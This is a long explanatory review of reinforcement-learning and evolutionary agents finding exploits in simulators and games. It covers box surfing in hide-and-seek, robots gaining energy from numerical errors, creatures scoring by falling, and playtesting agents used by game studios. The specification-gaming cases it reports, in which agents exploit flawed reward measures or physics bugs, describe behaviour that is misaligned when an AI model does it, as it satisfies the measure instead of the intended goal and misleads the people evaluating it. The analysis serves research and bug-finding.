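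Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the commercial ice hockey game NHL 26. They note that existing reinforcement learning methods already find exploits but tend to settle on a single solution. Their extension searches for several different good solutions, and in one experiment it found six ways to beat the goalkeeper. Ordinary training may therefore be enough to show that a game has a weakness, but a developer who wants to fix every weakness has more reason to search for variety.

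Q\*bert would be a good game for a direct comparison, because the bug is known and easy to log. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention an existing method that adds a novelty criterion to evolution strategies, so researchers could train agents with and without it. The main obstacle is computing time. If novelty doubled the success rate from one run in three to two in three, researchers would need about 35 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 10 hours on 400 processors per run, the experiment would take about 280,000 processor-hours.

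## Box surfing and ramp exploits in hide-and-seek

Q\*bert and CoastRunners stay the same throughout an agent's training, but when two teams of agents learn by playing against each other, every improvement by one team changes the problem for the other. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, describes teams trained this way to play hide-and-seek. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes and look over the walls of the hiders' shelters. The researchers hadn't expected this behavior, which emerged without a novelty bonus or an archive.

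### The rules of the game

The game takes place in an arena simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The arena has randomly generated walls and rooms, plus boxes and ramps that the agents can move. Each team has one to three agents. According to a summary by the technology news site Packt Hub, an agent moves by applying a horizontal force to itself. It can also turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

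An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 (40%) are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also get a penalty for going too far outside the play area. They earn nothing for touching a box or climbing a ramp.

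Excluding that penalty, a seeker's total over the remaining 144 steps is between −144 and 144. If the hiders stay inside a closed shelter, the seeker scores −144. If it gets a view over the wall with 60 steps left and keeps a hider in sight, it scores −84 + 60 = −24. Any way past a wall therefore raises the seeker's reward as soon as it works, even if the seeker is slow or clumsy.

The agents trained by self-play, learning from games against opponents that were also learning. The learning algorithm was PPO, with a weak entropy term, weighted at only 0.01, to encourage undirected exploration. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to grab an object, entropy is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the term adds at most 0.007 to the training objective.

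### Six stages of strategy

The teams' strategies developed in six stages. The table combines timings from Packt Hub and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which includes interviews with the researchers.

| Stage | Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | from the start | Hiders run away and seekers follow them |
| Shelters | 25 million | Hiders barricade themselves in with boxes and walls |
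| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to a shelter and climb over the wall |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes in advance |

Researchers use the term autocurriculum for such a sequence of challenges, which competing agents create for one another. Chasing was useless once the hiders had shelters, so the seekers had a reason to learn to use ramps, which in turn gave the hiders a reason to lock the ramps away. Joel Leibo of DeepMind, who wrote about this process with three colleagues in 2019, told Quanta Magazine that the history of life might work similarly, with each innovation forcing other species to adapt.

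Competition doesn't always produce new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who keeps countering the opponent's last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The hide-and-seek agents avoided this kind of cycle for six stages, probably because a locked ramp or a barricaded door changes what the other team can do for the rest of the episode.

The researchers had expected the agents to chase, hide and build forts, and Quanta Magazine reports that none of the first four stages surprised them. After ramp defence appeared, they suspected that the experiment had run its course, but box surfing emerged only after another 270 million episodes, or about 65 billion steps of play at 240 steps per episode.

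### How box surfing works

The boxes are too tall to climb from the floor. To surf, a seeker first pushes a box next to one of the locked ramps. The seeker climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it and moves. The box slides along with the seeker on top, high enough to see over the walls.

A real person couldn't travel this way. When someone standing on a box pushes it forwards with their feet, the box pushes them backwards equally hard, and the two forces cancel out. OpenAI, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, explains that the agents can apply a force to themselves whether or not they are on the ground. This force acts on the agent from outside, without an opposite force on anything else.

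Suppose that an agent of mass m grips a box of mass M, so that the two move as one body. If the move action applies a force F and the friction between the box and the floor is f, then whenever F is greater than f the pair accelerates at

a = (F − f)/(m + M).

For a real rider, the outside force F is zero, so the box stays where it is. The simplification is harmless on the floor, because a real floor does push a walking person forwards, and it becomes an exploit only when the agent stands on something that can slide.

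Box surfing exploited a flaw in the action rule that the researchers had added, which turned "move" into an outside force on the agent. MuJoCo, the physics engine, correctly calculated what happens when such a force pulls on an agent that is holding a box. OpenAI's tweet announcing the results, reproduced by The Sociable, said that the agents had used tools "to break our simulated physics", which is slightly misleading for box surfing. A different action rule could remove the exploit without changing the physics engine. If every move also applied an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent was standing on, agents could still walk across ramps and boxes, but an agent gripping the box it stood on would stay in place.

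### Exploits with ramps and open space

Ramp use was an intended solution, but the agents also learned two unintended tricks with ramps. Some hiders removed ramps from the arena. Dharna and colleagues explain that these hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, until it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

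OpenAI attributes the removal of ramps to MuJoCo's contact physics, the part of the engine that handles bodies touching each other. Such engines commonly let solid bodies overlap a little and then push them apart. When an agent wedges a ramp into a corner, several surfaces push on it at once, and the combined push may send it out through the wall. A similar push could throw a seeker into the air. This mechanism is an inference from how such engines usually work, but both exploits would come from faults in the simulated collisions, so changing the agents' move action, as suggested for box surfing, might not prevent them.

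Removing a ramp is a stronger defence than locking it, because a seeker can still climb a locked ramp to get onto a box. If the hiders pushed every ramp through the wall, the seekers couldn't get onto the boxes to surf them.

Hiders found another exploit in early versions of the environment, when the floor had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders grabbed a movable wall during their head start and ran away backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This strategy always won because a hider that is never seen earns the maximum reward. The researchers stopped it by enclosing the play area and penalising agents that left it. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's post instead describes hiders that ran off with a box, and did so only in rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the environment.

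Running away is much easier to discover than surfing. The hider only has to hold an object and keep moving, and the seekers stand still for the first 96 steps. After that, the hider earns a point for every step it stays hidden, so ordinary training can improve the escape gradually. The ramp tricks need a more precise angle, but agents that already often push ramps against walls have many chances to find it.

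### Did exploration lead to the exploits?

OpenAI states in its post about the experiment that the agents had no direct incentive to explore, so under the test used for the other cases, directed exploration played no part in these discoveries. Competition pushed the agents into situations they wouldn't otherwise have met, as a novelty bonus is meant to do, but self-play doesn't reward a state for being unfamiliar. If the hiders had never learned to lock the ramps, the seekers could have kept using them in the same way indefinitely without losing any reward.

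Competition mattered mainly because it gave the seekers a reason to surf boxes. While the ramps were free to move, a seeker could carry one to the shelter and climb in, so riding a box would have gained it little. Once the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, a seeker could still climb them but not move them. Surfing then earned an immediate reward because it let the seeker stay at that height while travelling to the shelter.

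It is harder to say how the seekers first came to ride a box. Seekers that already knew how to use ramps would often have tried to climb the locked ones. If a box happened to be next to a locked ramp, a seeker could have stepped onto the box by accident. From there, it needed only to grab the box, move, and see a hider over a wall to earn a reward. The seekers could then have learned the earlier steps one at a time, starting with how to get from the ramp onto a box and ending with how to bring a box to the ramp. Salimans and Chen's agent learned Montezuma's Revenge in a similar order, from the end of the game backwards, but the researchers had arranged that order.

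The long wait before box surfing could mean that accidental rides were extremely rare or that the seekers were slow to learn from them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a box ends up beside a ramp in one episode out of 100, that a seeker steps onto it in one of 100 such episodes, and that it then rides to a shelter one time in ten. That would give one ride in every 100,000 episodes, or 2,700 rides during the 270 million episodes after ramp defence appeared. In that case, slow learning would explain the wait better than a lack of accidental rides.

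Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by recording each time a seeker moves more than a metre while gripping a box beneath its feet. They could also train new seekers against hiders that no longer learn, some of which lock the ramps and some of which leave them free. If only the seekers facing locked ramps learn to surf, then ramp defence led seekers to surf. Starting some of the new seekers on top of a box would show how much of the delay before surfing appeared was due to the difficulty of getting onto one.

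### Batch size and random layouts

The learning algorithm updates the agents after collecting a batch of experience. OpenAI measured how the batch size affected the time and number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. With batches of 32,000 or more, the number of episodes hardly depended on the batch size, though training was much faster with larger batches. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence within the episodes allowed.

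One possible reason is that small batches often contain no example of a rare success. If a useful event occurs once in 20,000 samples, a batch of 8,000 includes at least one example 33% of the time, compared with 55% for a batch of 16,000 and 80% for one of 32,000. The agents see the same number of successes over the whole of training, but with small batches, more updates use data that contains no successes, and those updates can undo what the agents have just learned. Small batches also make every update noisier, which could have the same effect. In both explanations, batch size affects whether agents keep a discovery more than whether they make it.

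This experiment ended at ramp defence, so it doesn't show what batch size box surfing requires. It does show that agents with the same rewards and number of episodes can learn very different strategies. A failure to reproduce an exploit may therefore reflect the training settings more than how well the agents explored.

Baker and colleagues also found that when they randomised the environment less, the agents reached fewer of the six stages. In some of these runs, the hiders learned a simpler strategy of running away and using boxes as movable shields.

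Random layouts can help agents explore by starting episodes with useful arrangements of objects that they would seldom produce themselves. A ramp may start next to a shelter wall in one episode, and a box next to a ramp in another. Unlike an archive, random generation doesn't favour new states. It also can't produce states that arise only from skilled play. In hide-and-seek, opponents produced those states, for example when the hiders locked every ramp.

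### Agents rewarded only for novelty

Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for novelty. Most of these received a count-based bonus, and the researchers varied which information defined a state. In the simplest version, the state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, so an agent could earn a large bonus only by moving boxes to new places. In the fullest version, the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. They also tried a bonus based on random network distillation (RND).

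The agents moved the boxes less as the description of the state included more information. A hypothetical arena of 30 by 30 squares with one box shows why. If only the box's position counts, there are 900 states, and the agent has to push the box to reach a new one. If the agent's own position counts too, there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 states, and the agent can visit 900 of them by walking around without touching the box. One push then makes all 900 squares count as new again, so the agent needs to move the box only about once every 900 steps to keep reaching new states.

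According to OpenAI, the agents trained for novelty moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while those trained on hide-and-seek built shelters. The company concluded that competition will be the more scalable way to produce skills people care about as simulated worlds become more complex. That may be right about useful skills, but an agent that is poor at building shelters can still be good at finding bugs.

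The novelty agents differed from the hide-and-seek agents in several ways at once, so the comparison isn't an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. The novelty agents had no reward for hiding or seeking, and so no opponents, and their episodes began from different starting positions. The researchers also measured how far boxes and agents moved and did not count exploits. A box ridden across the arena adds as much to the total as one pushed the same distance, so even frequent surfing could have gone unnoticed.

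Some novelty bonuses might well encourage physics exploits. If the state includes an agent's height or velocity, launching itself off a ramp takes the agent to states it has rarely visited, so the bonus would give it a reason to repeat the launch even if there were no hiders to find. But the novelty agents had no opponents to lock ramps away or build shelters, so they may have met fewer of the situations that led to surfing.

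A direct test of whether a novelty bonus speeds up the discovery of box surfing would add a small one for the seekers and keep the game, the opponents and the team rewards unchanged. If surfing appeared after 100 million episodes in most runs, instead of 380 million, the bonus would have sped up its discovery. If it appeared no sooner, competition alone would be about as good at finding this exploit as competition with the bonus. The result would depend on what the bonus counted as novel, since seekers rewarded for reaching new parts of the arena might neglect the boxes.

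### Later versions of the experiment

The closest reproduction is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents software for training agents on thousands of processor cores at once. Mei and colleagues report that it reached the same solution quality in hide-and-seek as OpenAI's training system, three times as fast when CPUs ran the agents' networks and five times as fast with GPUs. These speedups are in elapsed time, so they reflect faster computing and don't mean that the agents needed fewer episodes. The team also used more than 15,000 cores to train agents on a harder variant of the game. Yi Wu co-wrote both this paper and the original, so the reproduction is less independent. Mei and colleagues list four stages of strategy where OpenAI described six, so their work supports the sequence up to ramp defence better than it supports box surfing.

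Smaller versions of the game have also produced the early stages. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses 80-step episodes in an arena with a single room, two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents went through four stages, including ramp use. A subgame is the part of a game that follows from an intermediate position, so training on subgames lets agents practise from partway through an episode. An algorithm that chose rarely visited positions would resemble an archive, and researchers could use it to test whether restarts make box surfing appear earlier.

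Seekers can learn to use ramps without an opponent that learns. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), one seeker has to use a ramp to get into a room where a hider stays in a fixed place. After 25 million steps, the success rates of five training methods ranged from 6.4% to 99.7%. OpenAI's seekers took about 100 million episodes, or 24 billion steps, to learn to use ramps, but they also had to learn to chase hiders that moved and built shelters. The results on the smaller task suggest that competition is unnecessary once someone has set up a situation in which a ramp is useful. The same may be true of box surfing if researchers lock the ramps themselves, but they would have to know in advance to create that situation, which they didn't in 2019.

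*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) used much less training than OpenAI and got less far. It trained agents on four levels of increasing difficulty. The hiders learned to run from the seekers crudely after 160,000 steps and more efficiently over the next two million. Their reward dropped sharply when the second level began, at 5.7 million steps, and again when the third began, at 12.8 million. The last level began at 15.7 million steps, equivalent to about 65,000 of OpenAI's episodes. OpenAI's agents needed nearly 400 times as many episodes just to start building shelters, so box surfing was unlikely to appear with this little training.

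The most recent version uses a pretrained model instead of training from scratch. In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one hider prepared the scene and then handed over to one seeker. The agents saw only computer-generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its attempts and wrote down lessons it could consult in later rounds. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round (within about 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth (within about 50). When one seeker's first jump fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

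Chi and colleagues warn against using the comparison with OpenAI's millions of episodes to measure how much faster their agents learn, because their agents already knew about objects and tools from pretraining. They may also have learned about the 2019 experiment itself, which received wide press coverage. The written lessons also let an agent record a trick that worked once and use it in the next round, whereas PPO usually needs many successes before the policy changes noticeably.

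Chi and colleagues describe shelters and ramp crossings but no box surfing. Knowledge of the real world might make surfing harder to find, because nothing a model has learned about real boxes suggests that it can slide one across the floor while standing on it. OpenAI's agents started without this knowledge. Researchers could test this idea by running the pretrained agents in an arena where the ramps are already locked and the original move action still applies, then counting the games played before a seeker tries to ride a box.

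## Physics exploits in simulated robots

Box surfing helped the seekers immediately because it let them see over walls. Researchers who evolve simulated robots have seen many similar exploits, in which a robot gains speed or height from an error in the simulation. Some robots have also developed strange behaviour that didn't make them faster or stronger, because an algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the best robot found for each type of behaviour.

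### A grid of behaviour types

MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm, not a form of reinforcement learning. It changes a robot's controller at random and scores each run as a whole, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards of individual steps. It is relevant to exploring agents because Go-Explore's archive of cells derives from it.

To use the algorithm, explain Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, a researcher chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features in which the robots should differ, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid. One cell might be for tall, light robots and another for short, heavy ones. The search then proceeds as follows:

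1. Generate some random solutions, measure their performance and features, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its solution.
3. Run the copy and measure its performance and features.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant. Then return to step 2.

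The copy may belong in a different cell from its parent, so a heavy robot can be the ancestor of a light one. The first solution to reach an empty cell stays there, even if it performs badly, until a better one of the same type replaces it. An algorithm that selects only for speed would usually discard a slow robot before its descendants could improve.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because it is impossible to fill or because the search failed to find a solution that exists. An empty cell is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is impossible.

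### Walking without feet

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a grid of gaits for a six-legged robot to use if it was damaged. If a leg broke, the robot would try gaits from the grid until one worked. They described each gait by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, in five levels from 0 to 100%, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells. Performance was the distance the robot moved forward in five simulated seconds.

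Each controller had 36 parameters with 21 possible values each, which allowed about 4 × 10^47 combinations. The search began with 400 random controllers, and each copy differed from its original in just under two parameters on average. Filling one grid required 40 million simulated runs, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer.

One cell was for gaits in which none of the six feet touched the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the team thought this cell was impossible to fill. When the search filled it, the team watched a video of the gait and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. The robot started each run standing on its feet, but the first few tenths of a second didn't count.

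The controller's design probably helped. It kept the lowest segment of each leg vertical, so when the robot was upside down, its feet pointed upwards and its elbows could reach the floor.

Elbow-walking is a legitimate solution that doesn't depend on any known flaw in the physics. The researchers didn't foresee it because they had assumed that a walking robot must use its feet. The real robot might not be able to walk this way, because the simulator may misjudge how well the elbows grip the floor. The real robot also estimated its speed with a camera mounted on top, which would end up underneath.

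Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, which also kept the best controller for each cell but generated every controller from scratch. The table gives the medians of eight searches with each method, after 20 million runs per search.

| Result | MAP-Elites | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 12,968 (83%) | 8,624 (55%) |
| Average speed of stored gaits | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
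| Fastest gait | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

Both methods kept an archive, so the difference shows the benefit of building new controllers from stored ones. The researchers don't report whether random sampling filled the cell for gaits without foot contact. It may well have, because a robot that falls on its back and waves its legs in the air makes no foot contact. Turning such a fall into a walk would have been harder without building on earlier attempts.

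Elbow-walking very probably emerged because of the archive. Any search that tries millions of random controllers will flip some robots over, but one that selects only for speed is unlikely to keep a robot that lies on its back. To test this, researchers could run the same search for speed alone and log every controller that moves the robot forward without using its feet.

### Forcing open a disabled gripper

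Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The anthology reports that the arm could grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, they prevented the gripper from opening or closing and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily.

The search found a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm first pushed the box towards its own base and moved the gripper closer. It then swept the gripper quickly across the table and struck the box so that the impact forced the fingers apart and they closed around it. Once the arm held the box, it could carry it to many more positions.

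The anthology doesn't explain how the researchers disabled the gripper, so it is unclear whether this was a flaw or a legitimate solution. If a motor held the fingers shut with limited force, a hard enough blow could open them, and the motor would then press them against the box. A real gripper of this kind might behave the same way, but one with a mechanical lock would not. The anthology lists the case among those that revealed bugs, whereas it lists elbow-walking among valid solutions. The most likely flaw is that the researchers had not disabled the gripper as fully as they thought, in which case the physics engine may have worked correctly.

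The search kept this trick because a held box could fill cells in the archive that a pushed box couldn't. But a task that required lifting the box would have rewarded the trick too. In a similar case from 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated arm to a target in mid-air. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot a little. The arm reached the target by repeating this movement.

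Evolution took five times as long as with a working motor, but the anthology mentions no archive or reward for novelty. Ordinary selection can therefore work around a disabled part when the task depends on it. The verdict for the gripper case is "cannot tell" because the evidence doesn't show whether the archive was necessary.

### Falling instead of walking

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the neural networks that moved them. To get them to walk, he selected for average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

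A creature scored on its average speed can do well by falling over. If a uniform pole 10 metres tall tips over around its base, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he evolved creatures to jump. At first he measured the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by evolving into towers that didn't move. He then measured the maximum height of the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as those of creatures that really jumped.

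These exploits relied on a flaw in the performance measure, not an error in the physics, since real towers also fall and real poles also swing. A slightly taller body falls slightly further, so ordinary selection could improve the trick gradually. The anthology describes no search for novelty, so directed exploration probably played no part.

### Energy from numerical errors

Some of the swimmers that Sims evolved moved at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant within each time step.

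A body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring shows how this creates energy. If x is its position, v its velocity and h the length of a time step, Euler's method gives

x_new = x + hv and v_new = v − hω²x,

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. The energy per unit of mass is E = (v² + ω²x²)/2. Putting the new position and velocity into this formula gives

E_new = (1 + ω²h²)E.

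Without friction, a real swing would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. The force pulling the part back should grow as the part moves outwards, but Euler's method uses the weaker force from the start of the step for the whole step, so the part swings too far.

The error is much larger for fast movements. With time steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy of a part that swings once a second grows by about 4% every second. At ten swings a second, it grows about 50-fold every second. Drag from the simulated water removes energy, so slow strokes can look realistic while a fast twitch gains more energy than it loses. Small parts are more prone to this error because a lighter part swings faster on the same spring. Sims's creatures had joints and muscles instead of springs, but the same kind of error could accumulate in their movements.

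Shorter time steps reduce the error but require more computation. Another remedy is to calculate the new velocity first and use it to update the position. With reasonably short steps, this small change keeps the energy of the swing close to its true value.

Sims's simulator also had a bug in how it handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

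Cheney and colleagues later found that their soft robots could get energy from the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer blocks. Evolution produced very small bodies, whose lowest blocks sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of how deep a body sinks into it. A body that sinks ten times as deep because of a longer time step therefore gets 100 times as much energy. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

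Both energy exploits improved performance directly. A creature that twitched a little faster swam a little further, so selection for speed was enough to favour it. Directed exploration probably did not contribute to either discovery, although nobody has published a comparison.

An archive wouldn't prevent such exploits, and it might preserve some that ordinary selection would discard. Suppose that a numerical error lets a robot on its back drift 5 centimetres. Almost any robot that can walk would beat it in a contest for speed, but it may be the best solution so far in the cell for gaits without foot contact. The archive can then keep it as a starting point for stronger versions of the exploit.

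### Curious robots

Reinforcement learning agents can also explore a simulated body out of curiosity. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained a robot arm with two cubes and a small humanoid robot for 100,000 episodes each. Their only reward was based on prediction error, as in the Pong experiment:

r = tanh(10 × error²).

The arm first pushed the cubes around. After about 25,000 episodes it could reliably pick one up, and after 40,000 it deliberately carried cubes out of its workspace. Later it balanced them on their edges and corners. It did not develop the extreme spinning that researchers had seen in a related experiment.

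The humanoid spent about its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance, because the simulation ended an episode early if the robot tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. By about 40,000 episodes it had learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to discover how to sit down without exceeding the limit. The limit was meant to prevent falls, so sitting down was a legitimate way to reach the floor. The robot's only reward was for curiosity, which encouraged it to reach the floor because there were new movements to predict there.

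Groth and colleagues report no simulator glitches, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They identified behaviours by watching the robots, and their measurements covered only reaching, lifting and walking. Their set-up may also have made glitches less likely. The tanh function limits the reward to 1 per step, and an error of 0.5 already earns 0.99, so a body part that suddenly shot across the room would earn little more than a moderate surprise. A filter also smoothed the humanoid's movements, which would have made rapid twitching difficult.

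A glitch could also have appeared and then disappeared during training, as many of the robots' skills did. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and later used some of the copies to teach the arm to lift a cube. Someone could replay all 1,000 copies from a run and check them for sudden jumps in energy or speed.

In the more recent *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent invents tasks for a simulated robot, writes a program to check whether each attempt succeeded, and improves the robot's skills. It keeps a bank of solved tasks and retests some of them to make sure the robot can still do them. The system practises a wide range of tasks because training only on the requested one could produce skills that depend on the simulator's particular geometry and dynamics.

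Practising many tasks should make a skill less dependent on any single quirk of the simulator, but it also gives the robot more chances to find quirks. The agent's own success checks can also be flawed. For example, if a check only tests whether a cup is higher than a shelf, a collision error that throws the cup into the air would count as a success.

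## Searching for game bugs on purpose

Game studios have reason to look for exploits, because players tend to find any that testers miss. Some studios now run exploring agents on games in development. These experiments can give better evidence about exploration than chance discoveries do, because researchers can plant bugs with known triggers and compare several methods on the same map.

### Blocking known exploits in NHL 26

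The most informative comparison so far comes from Electronic Arts (EA), where Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents in the ordinary way to score against the goalkeeper in NHL 26. Nine agents settled on a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven settled on a backhand shot from the right.

The researchers then trained agents one after another and kept a list of their strategies. A new agent earned no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot as a listed strategy and from within 2 metres of the same spot. In ten rounds, this search found both ordinary strategies and eight others. One such experiment took 14 hours, while the ordinary runs took 16 to 152 minutes each.

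When EA first tried the method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. EA doesn't disclose which six, but ordinary training found only two strategies, so it probably missed at least four of these exploits. Ordinary training found no third strategy in 20 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance of finding one at 14% per run. So finding the others in a run of that length very probably required blocking the known strategies.

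The ordinary agents may well have scored from other positions early in training and then dropped those shots for a more reliable one. If so, the search mainly helped the agents keep and repeat their discoveries. The list resembles an archive, but agents use it to avoid old strategies rather than restart from them.

### Language models as testers

In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) built a game tester at Riot Games that needs no training. A language model plays the game by giving commands such as "talk to this character" and reports anything that seems wrong. They tested it on an unpublished role-playing game, so the models could not have read a walkthrough.

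The game had 48 test scenarios, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. The tester's only information was who gave out the quest and where to start. A second language model, with access to the game's code and the list of planted bugs, judged each report.

| Model | Planted bugs found (of 48) | Other real bugs found | Share of reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 8.3% |
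| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 10.7% |

Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per trial and the other two models had 30, which may explain part of the difference. Each model also had only one attempt at each planted bug. Finding 31 of 48 is compatible with a true success rate from about 50% to 77%.

The tester has no novelty bonus and doesn't restart from an archive, so these results show that a goal and some knowledge of games are enough to find many bugs. That knowledge also helps the model recognise a fault. For example, one category of planted bug includes an item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. A curious agent might collect the item without any sign that the drop rate was wrong. But Maniar and Banatt compared models rather than ways of exploring, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search for novelty would have found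 the 17 bugs that Astra missed.

### Choose what counts as new

An exploring agent needs a rule for when two states count as the same, and most testing studies base it on the character's position. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) used a map 500 metres square with jumps, climbable walls and elevators, and stored a new point only if it was more than 5 metres from every earlier one. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) stored a point every metre on maps up to 1.5 kilometres square.

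Closer spacing means more points to store and search, though Lu and colleagues needed only about a megabyte for 200,000 of them. Wide spacing can stop the search at an obstacle, because a random agent may have to make several difficult jumps in a row before the program saves its progress. On a coverage map, the explored area then ends at an obstacle that players can cross.

A character's position is also a poor guide to what it is doing. In *CA2*, Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026) point out that the same game state can lead the program to run different code depending on the player's action. They therefore let agents observe the call stack, a list of the functions the game is running. In the survival game Crafter, they tracked 293 functions and kept 94 as possible test targets after removing those that run at every step. Agents that could observe the call stack were better at reaching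 a chosen function than those that couldn't. The agents learned from recordings of human testers and didn't search for novelty, but a bonus for rarely used functions would be a natural extension.

A rule tailored to one game can fail when agents do something unexpected. In NHL 26, the first version of the program recorded a strategy only after a shot, so it missed the strategies of some agents that scored without shooting. Another agent shot from two places depending on where it started. The program stored the average position, so about a third of the agent's shots lay outside the blocked circle and would still have earned a reward. If later agents keep returning to an old strategy, the rule probably needs changing.

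### Choose a bonus or an archive

Gordillo and colleagues gave their agents a count-based bonus. If N is the number of visits to the nearest stored point, the reward is

R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500),

which falls from about 0.5 on the first visit to zero on the 500th. With 320 agents training in parallel, the search covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random but had the same restart points reached only the easily accessible areas. They failed to cross a series of rocks and never found a bridge that was the only way into one part of the map.

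Lu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about learning, using the search phase of Go-Explore with its random actions. On the largest map, 16 agents on one machine covered the area that players were expected to reach in ten hours. When the researchers replaced the random actions with an agent trained on an RND bonus and kept the same restarts, coverage grew faster at first but ended lower.

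The restart intervals may explain much of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues restarted their agents every 128 steps from closely spaced points, so random actions only had to work over short distances. Gordillo and colleagues let each attempt run for 3,000 steps, with points further apart and obstacles that required skill. The two teams also used different maps and bonuses, so only an experiment that varies one factor at a time could identify the cause.

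For a studio, an archive with random actions is simpler if the game can restore saved states and the difficult passages are short. Training with a bonus takes more resources, but agents can learn to climb and jump reliably. Faults in the game can also disrupt training, which is a particular risk when the game is unfinished. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (Celemin, 2025), which describes work at Tencent, reports that a fault lasting a single frame can affect the whole training process. Celemin's system avoids this by using agents whose movement skills were already trained elsewhere. A separate program sends them to the parts of the map it has the least information about.

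### Choose where attempts restart

Gordillo and colleagues choose each restart point from a set of stored points, with a probability inversely proportional to its number of visits, so a point with 10 visits is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 100. Lu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones. Choosing among all stored points with equal probability covered far more of the large map than always starting in the same place, and favouring rarely visited points covered more still.

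Lu and colleagues also tried a rule based on the navigation mesh, the set of surfaces on which computer-controlled characters can walk. It favoured restarting agents at points close to parts of the mesh that no agent had reached. This was the quickest way to cover the mesh on the large map, but it found far fewer positions overall. Many bugs lie off the mesh, because the designers never expected anyone to go there. The rule can also keep restarting agents next to an unreachable place, so they suggest combining it with visit counts.

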